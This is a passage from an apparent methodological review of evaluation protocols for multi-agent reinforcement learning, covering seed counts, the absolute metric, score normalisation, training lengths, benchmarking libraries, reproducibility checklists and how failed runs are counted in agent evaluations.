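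Under the protocol, researchers should also compare a new method with at least the best published method of its kind, tune every baseline with the same computing budget, and test on more than one environment. Gorsane and colleagues want the designers of each benchmark to fix a compulsory set of tasks, so that researchers can't choose favourable ones after seeing the results.

The proposed reporting template has one column per algorithm. Its rows cover the exploration schedule, parameter sharing, the optimiser, eligibility traces and the treatment of dead agents, all of which can change SMAC scores by tens of points. Other rows cover hardware, evaluation settings and the version of each environment.

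Gorsane and colleagues demonstrated their protocol on Flatland, a simulation in which five trains must each find a route to a station. They trained independent Q-learning (IQL), VDN and QMIX ten times each, without tuning. QMIX had an interquartile mean return of 0.59 on the rescaled range, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.95. VDN scored 0.58 (0.13 to 0.95) and IQL 0.31 (0 to 0.80). They drew no firm conclusion from such wide intervals.

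Their own completed template omits the rows for reward normalisation, clipped updates and eligibility traces, so a reader cannot tell whether the program used them. It also lists an average running time of about nine and a half hours per algorithm, which could mean one run or all ten.

### Do the defaults work?

On the desktop computer that Hu and colleagues used, running one on-policy method ten times on each of SMAC's 14 maps would take about 105 days at 20 million training steps per run. Evaluation would add to this: if a battle lasts 100 steps, running 32 test episodes after every 10,000 training steps increases the number of simulated steps by about a third.

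Ten runs may still be too few. *Position* (2024), which examines the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, measured how often bootstrap intervals miss the true value. It concludes that researchers need at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment, or 20 to 50 times more computation than usual. Gorsane and colleagues took the figure of ten from Agarwal and colleagues, who pooled 26 Atari games, whereas the Flatland example had a single task. Ten is therefore a compromise between computation and reliability, and on small benchmarks it mainly helps detect large differences.

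The protocol's final score, called the absolute metric, is measured by playing 320 new episodes with the policy that looked best during training. The new episodes remove the luck in the evaluation that selected the policy, but the method still benefits from the choice among many saved policies. Suppose a team's true win rate varies independently from one evaluation to the next, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Two million steps contain 200 evaluations, and the policy that looks best would win about 77% of its new games. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it would win only about 71%. The metric therefore favours methods whose skill swings widely during training.

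Reporting the best saved policy, as the absolute metric does, is reasonable if users can also test many saved policies and keep the best. In offline learning they often cannot, so Formanek and colleagues recommend reporting the result at the end of a fixed training budget. The choice of checkpoint may also affect rankings. In the Flatland learning curves, IQL finished with a slightly higher return than VDN but scored lower on the absolute metric. Both differences are small relative to the uncertainty.

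**Normalisation.** The protocol's rescaled scores can change when researchers add or drop a method. *SACHI* (2026), which proposes a method for coordinating agents, sets the range using only the baselines' average returns, so its own method can score above 1. The new method's returns don't affect the scale, but the choice of baselines still does. If three baselines average 10, 16 and 18 and the new method averages 20, its rescaled score is 1.25. Without the weakest baseline, it is 2.

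Readers therefore cannot compare rescaled scores across papers, although one purpose of the protocol was to allow such comparisons. Win rates avoid this problem because they need no rescaling. For other scores, publishing the raw data would solve it, as would rescaling with fixed reference points such as Hanabi's maximum score of 25.

**Fixed training lengths.** The default training lengths are 20 million steps for on-policy methods such as PPO and 2 million for off-policy methods such as Q-learning. At the speeds Rutherford and colleagues measured on SMAX, these runs take about 20 and 12 minutes. On SMAC, where the game is slow, the on-policy run can take many times longer than the off-policy run. A method that does better under these defaults may do worse when both methods get the same number of games.

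Two million steps can also be too few for the hardest maps. Gorsane and colleagues argue that readers should interpret results as a function of the computing budget, and a full learning curve makes this easier than a score at one length. Papers also differ on which training lengths are standard. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025) trains for 2 million and 20 million steps and cites EPyMARL, the code of Papoudakis and colleagues, as precedent. *MARLlib* (2022), which introduces a software library, gives 4 million and 40 million for the EPyMARL results. The two papers may refer to different tasks.

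### Competitive and mixed games

The protocol works best when all agents share one reward, because a single return then measures the whole team's performance. In a competitive game, an agent's return also depends on its opponent. In a mixed game, where interests partly conflict, an agent can raise its own return by exploiting others. Gorsane and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to separate work on such games.

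Researchers can use exploitability, as Rudolph and colleagues did, in two-player zero-sum games that a computer can search completely. α-rank, which Gorsane and colleagues cite, handles larger sets of agents and games with more than two players. It models a population in which players keep switching to more successful strategies, and ranks strategies by the share of time the population would spend on each.

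Melting Pot, a suite of games from DeepMind, tests agents alongside partners and opponents they did not train with. This exposes conventions, which self-play can produce, that work only among agents trained together. The results depend on which unfamiliar partners and opponents are used, so researchers need to use the same set for every method.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* has three levels of checks for its mixed games, so another group can test part of the work without rerunning all of it. The first takes ten minutes and needs no graphics card. The second trains one algorithm in one environment and tests whether the learning curve falls within one standard error of the published curve. The third regenerates the full set of results, which takes several days on a cluster.

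### Tools that put the advice into code

InstaDeep's Python package *MARL-eval* implements the statistical part of the protocol. Researchers store their results by environment, task, algorithm, run and evaluation step, and the package produces the plots and tables. It stops if the methods in an environment differ in their tasks, number of runs or number of evaluation steps.

The protocol's own defaults break this rule. With an evaluation every 10,000 steps, an off-policy run has 200 evaluations and an on-policy run has 2,000. Researchers who compare QMIX with MAPPO must therefore evaluate MAPPO less often or discard some of its evaluations. The package would also be hard to use with a procedure such as AdaStop, which may stop training some methods earlier than others. If one run crashes, researchers must repeat it or drop a run from every other method, and the finished plots do not show which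 they did.

Other tools provide the algorithms themselves. EPyMARL extends the program that SMAC's developers released, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* extended it again. Mava is InstaDeep's library for training in JAX. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) introduced a library for PyTorch users that keeps all settings in separate configuration files, so another group can rerun an experiment without searching the code for hidden values. BenchMARL writes its results in the same format as Mava, which lets researchers compare methods across the two libraries.

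A shared library does not guarantee fair tuning. BenchMARL, for example, shares hyperparameters between methods by default where possible. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that BenchMARL users cannot configure communication between agents or the modelling of other agents as separate components. An ablation of either therefore takes more than a change in the configuration file.

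The developers' benchmarks also used fewer than ten seeds. Bettini and colleagues compared nine algorithms on three robot tasks with three seeds each, although they reported interquartile means and bootstrap intervals. *MARLlib* compared 17 algorithms on 23 tasks with four seeds, which required over 1,500 runs. Ten seeds would have required more than 3,900.

### What a "yes" on a checklist means

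NeurIPS has asked authors to complete a reproducibility checklist since 2019, according to *Open RL Benchmark* (2024). The checklist of Li and colleagues includes some of the conference's guidance, which does not require authors to release code but does require "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". Detailed instructions or a trained model can be enough, depending on the contribution.

Formanek and colleagues completed a similar checklist for their offline baselines and answered yes to 12 of its 14 items. They reported that one run takes between 20 minutes and 4 hours on a laptop graphics card, and that repeating everything on one card would take about 20 days. They answered no to providing trained models, explaining that anyone can retrain them quickly.

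A yes on a checklist item tells reviewers that the authors supplied a piece of information, even if it reveals a weak experiment. Authors who report only three runs can answer yes to the item on the number of runs, and those who gave their own method twice as many tuning trials as the baselines can answer yes if they describe the search. One item asks for the range of hyperparameters, how the authors chose among them and the final values, so authors may answer yes after leaving one of these out. The checklist also doesn't require anyone to rerun the code. *Open RL Benchmark* notes that researchers often stop maintaining their code after publication, so a program that worked at submission may fail a few years later.

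Publishing a seed does not always make a run reproducible. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports seeds 1, 2 and 3, but its program uses the seed only to label the runs and to set up a training schedule that none of the reported experiments use. The program never passes the seed to the random number generators that control the networks or the games, and it does not fix the library versions. Readers know this only because the paper discloses it. The three runs are still independent samples, so the reported spread is meaningful, but nobody can recreate a particular run from its seed.

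### What papers do

Singh and colleagues found little improvement in the 29 papers from 2022 that they added to the database of Gorsane and colleagues. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from a peak of 75% in 2021 to 63%. A fifth of the new papers did not state how they combined scores across runs, for example whether they used a mean or a median.

They write that the tendency to display a measure of spread went from 33.8% to 31%, but these are almost certainly the shares of papers that left it out, since Gorsane and colleagues had counted 26 of 75 papers (34.7%) without one. That would mean about 69% of the new papers reported a measure of spread.

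On this reading, nine of the 29 papers omitted the spread. The 95% interval for that share is about 17% to 49%, so the sample is too small to detect a moderate change in either direction. It is also too early to test the protocol, because researchers had probably finished most of these papers by the time the protocol appeared in September 2022.

Later evidence comes from smaller samples. Of the five offline papers that Formanek and colleagues examined in 2024, four used five seeds and one did not report how many it used. Two of the five did not report how often they evaluated. In 2025, *An Extended Benchmarking* found that multiagent papers still often omit training times, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues had asked papers to report seven years earlier.

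Recent papers tend to adopt some of the defaults and skip others, most often the ten runs:

- *Skill-Aligned Fairness* uses the protocol's training lengths and 100 evaluation episodes, but only four seeds.
- *Coordination Matters* gives means with 95% confidence intervals from five seeds.
- *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* gives standard deviations from three seeds.
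- *SACHI* reports interquartile means and bootstrap intervals, but scores each run by its average return over the last 5% of training instead of its best checkpoint.

Wijesundara and colleagues did use ten runs per method. These papers are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common full compliance is, but they show that researchers can adopt the statistical tools without doing enough runs to make them reliable, since an interval from three seeds looks much the same on a graph as one from ten.

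### Runs that never reach the score

Evaluations of language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have a related problem. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating such agents. None reported how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped alongside the headline score. A run here is one attempt at a task, which corresponds to an evaluation episode in a game.

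The programs treated failures in different ways. Masters and colleagues classed 31 entries as dropping them without a visible count, 11 as silently including them in the score, and nine as recording them somewhere other than next to the score. One repository appears in two groups. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and crashes on 20, its success rate is 60% when crashes count as failures and 75% when the program drops them.

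Masters and colleagues also found 37 cases in which two programs gave different success rates, costs or running times for comparable evidence. Changing only the scoring rule on stored outputs moved success rates by up to 20.9 percentage points and, on one benchmark, reversed the ranking of two models. They propose that researchers publish each score with a "rollout card" containing the full record of every attempt, the rule that turned the records into a score, and a list of what that rule left out. Other groups could then apply a different rule without running the agents again. If storage, privacy or licences prevent full publication, the card lists what is missing and why.

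The audit covers code, so it may miss failures that some papers using these repositories report by hand. It also doesn't directly cover games such as SMAC. But the template of Gorsane and colleagues has no row for failed or excluded training runs, although they can change a multiagent result just as much. If two of ten runs crash and the other eight win 90% of their games, the average win rate is 90% if the crashed runs are excluded and 72% if they count as zero.
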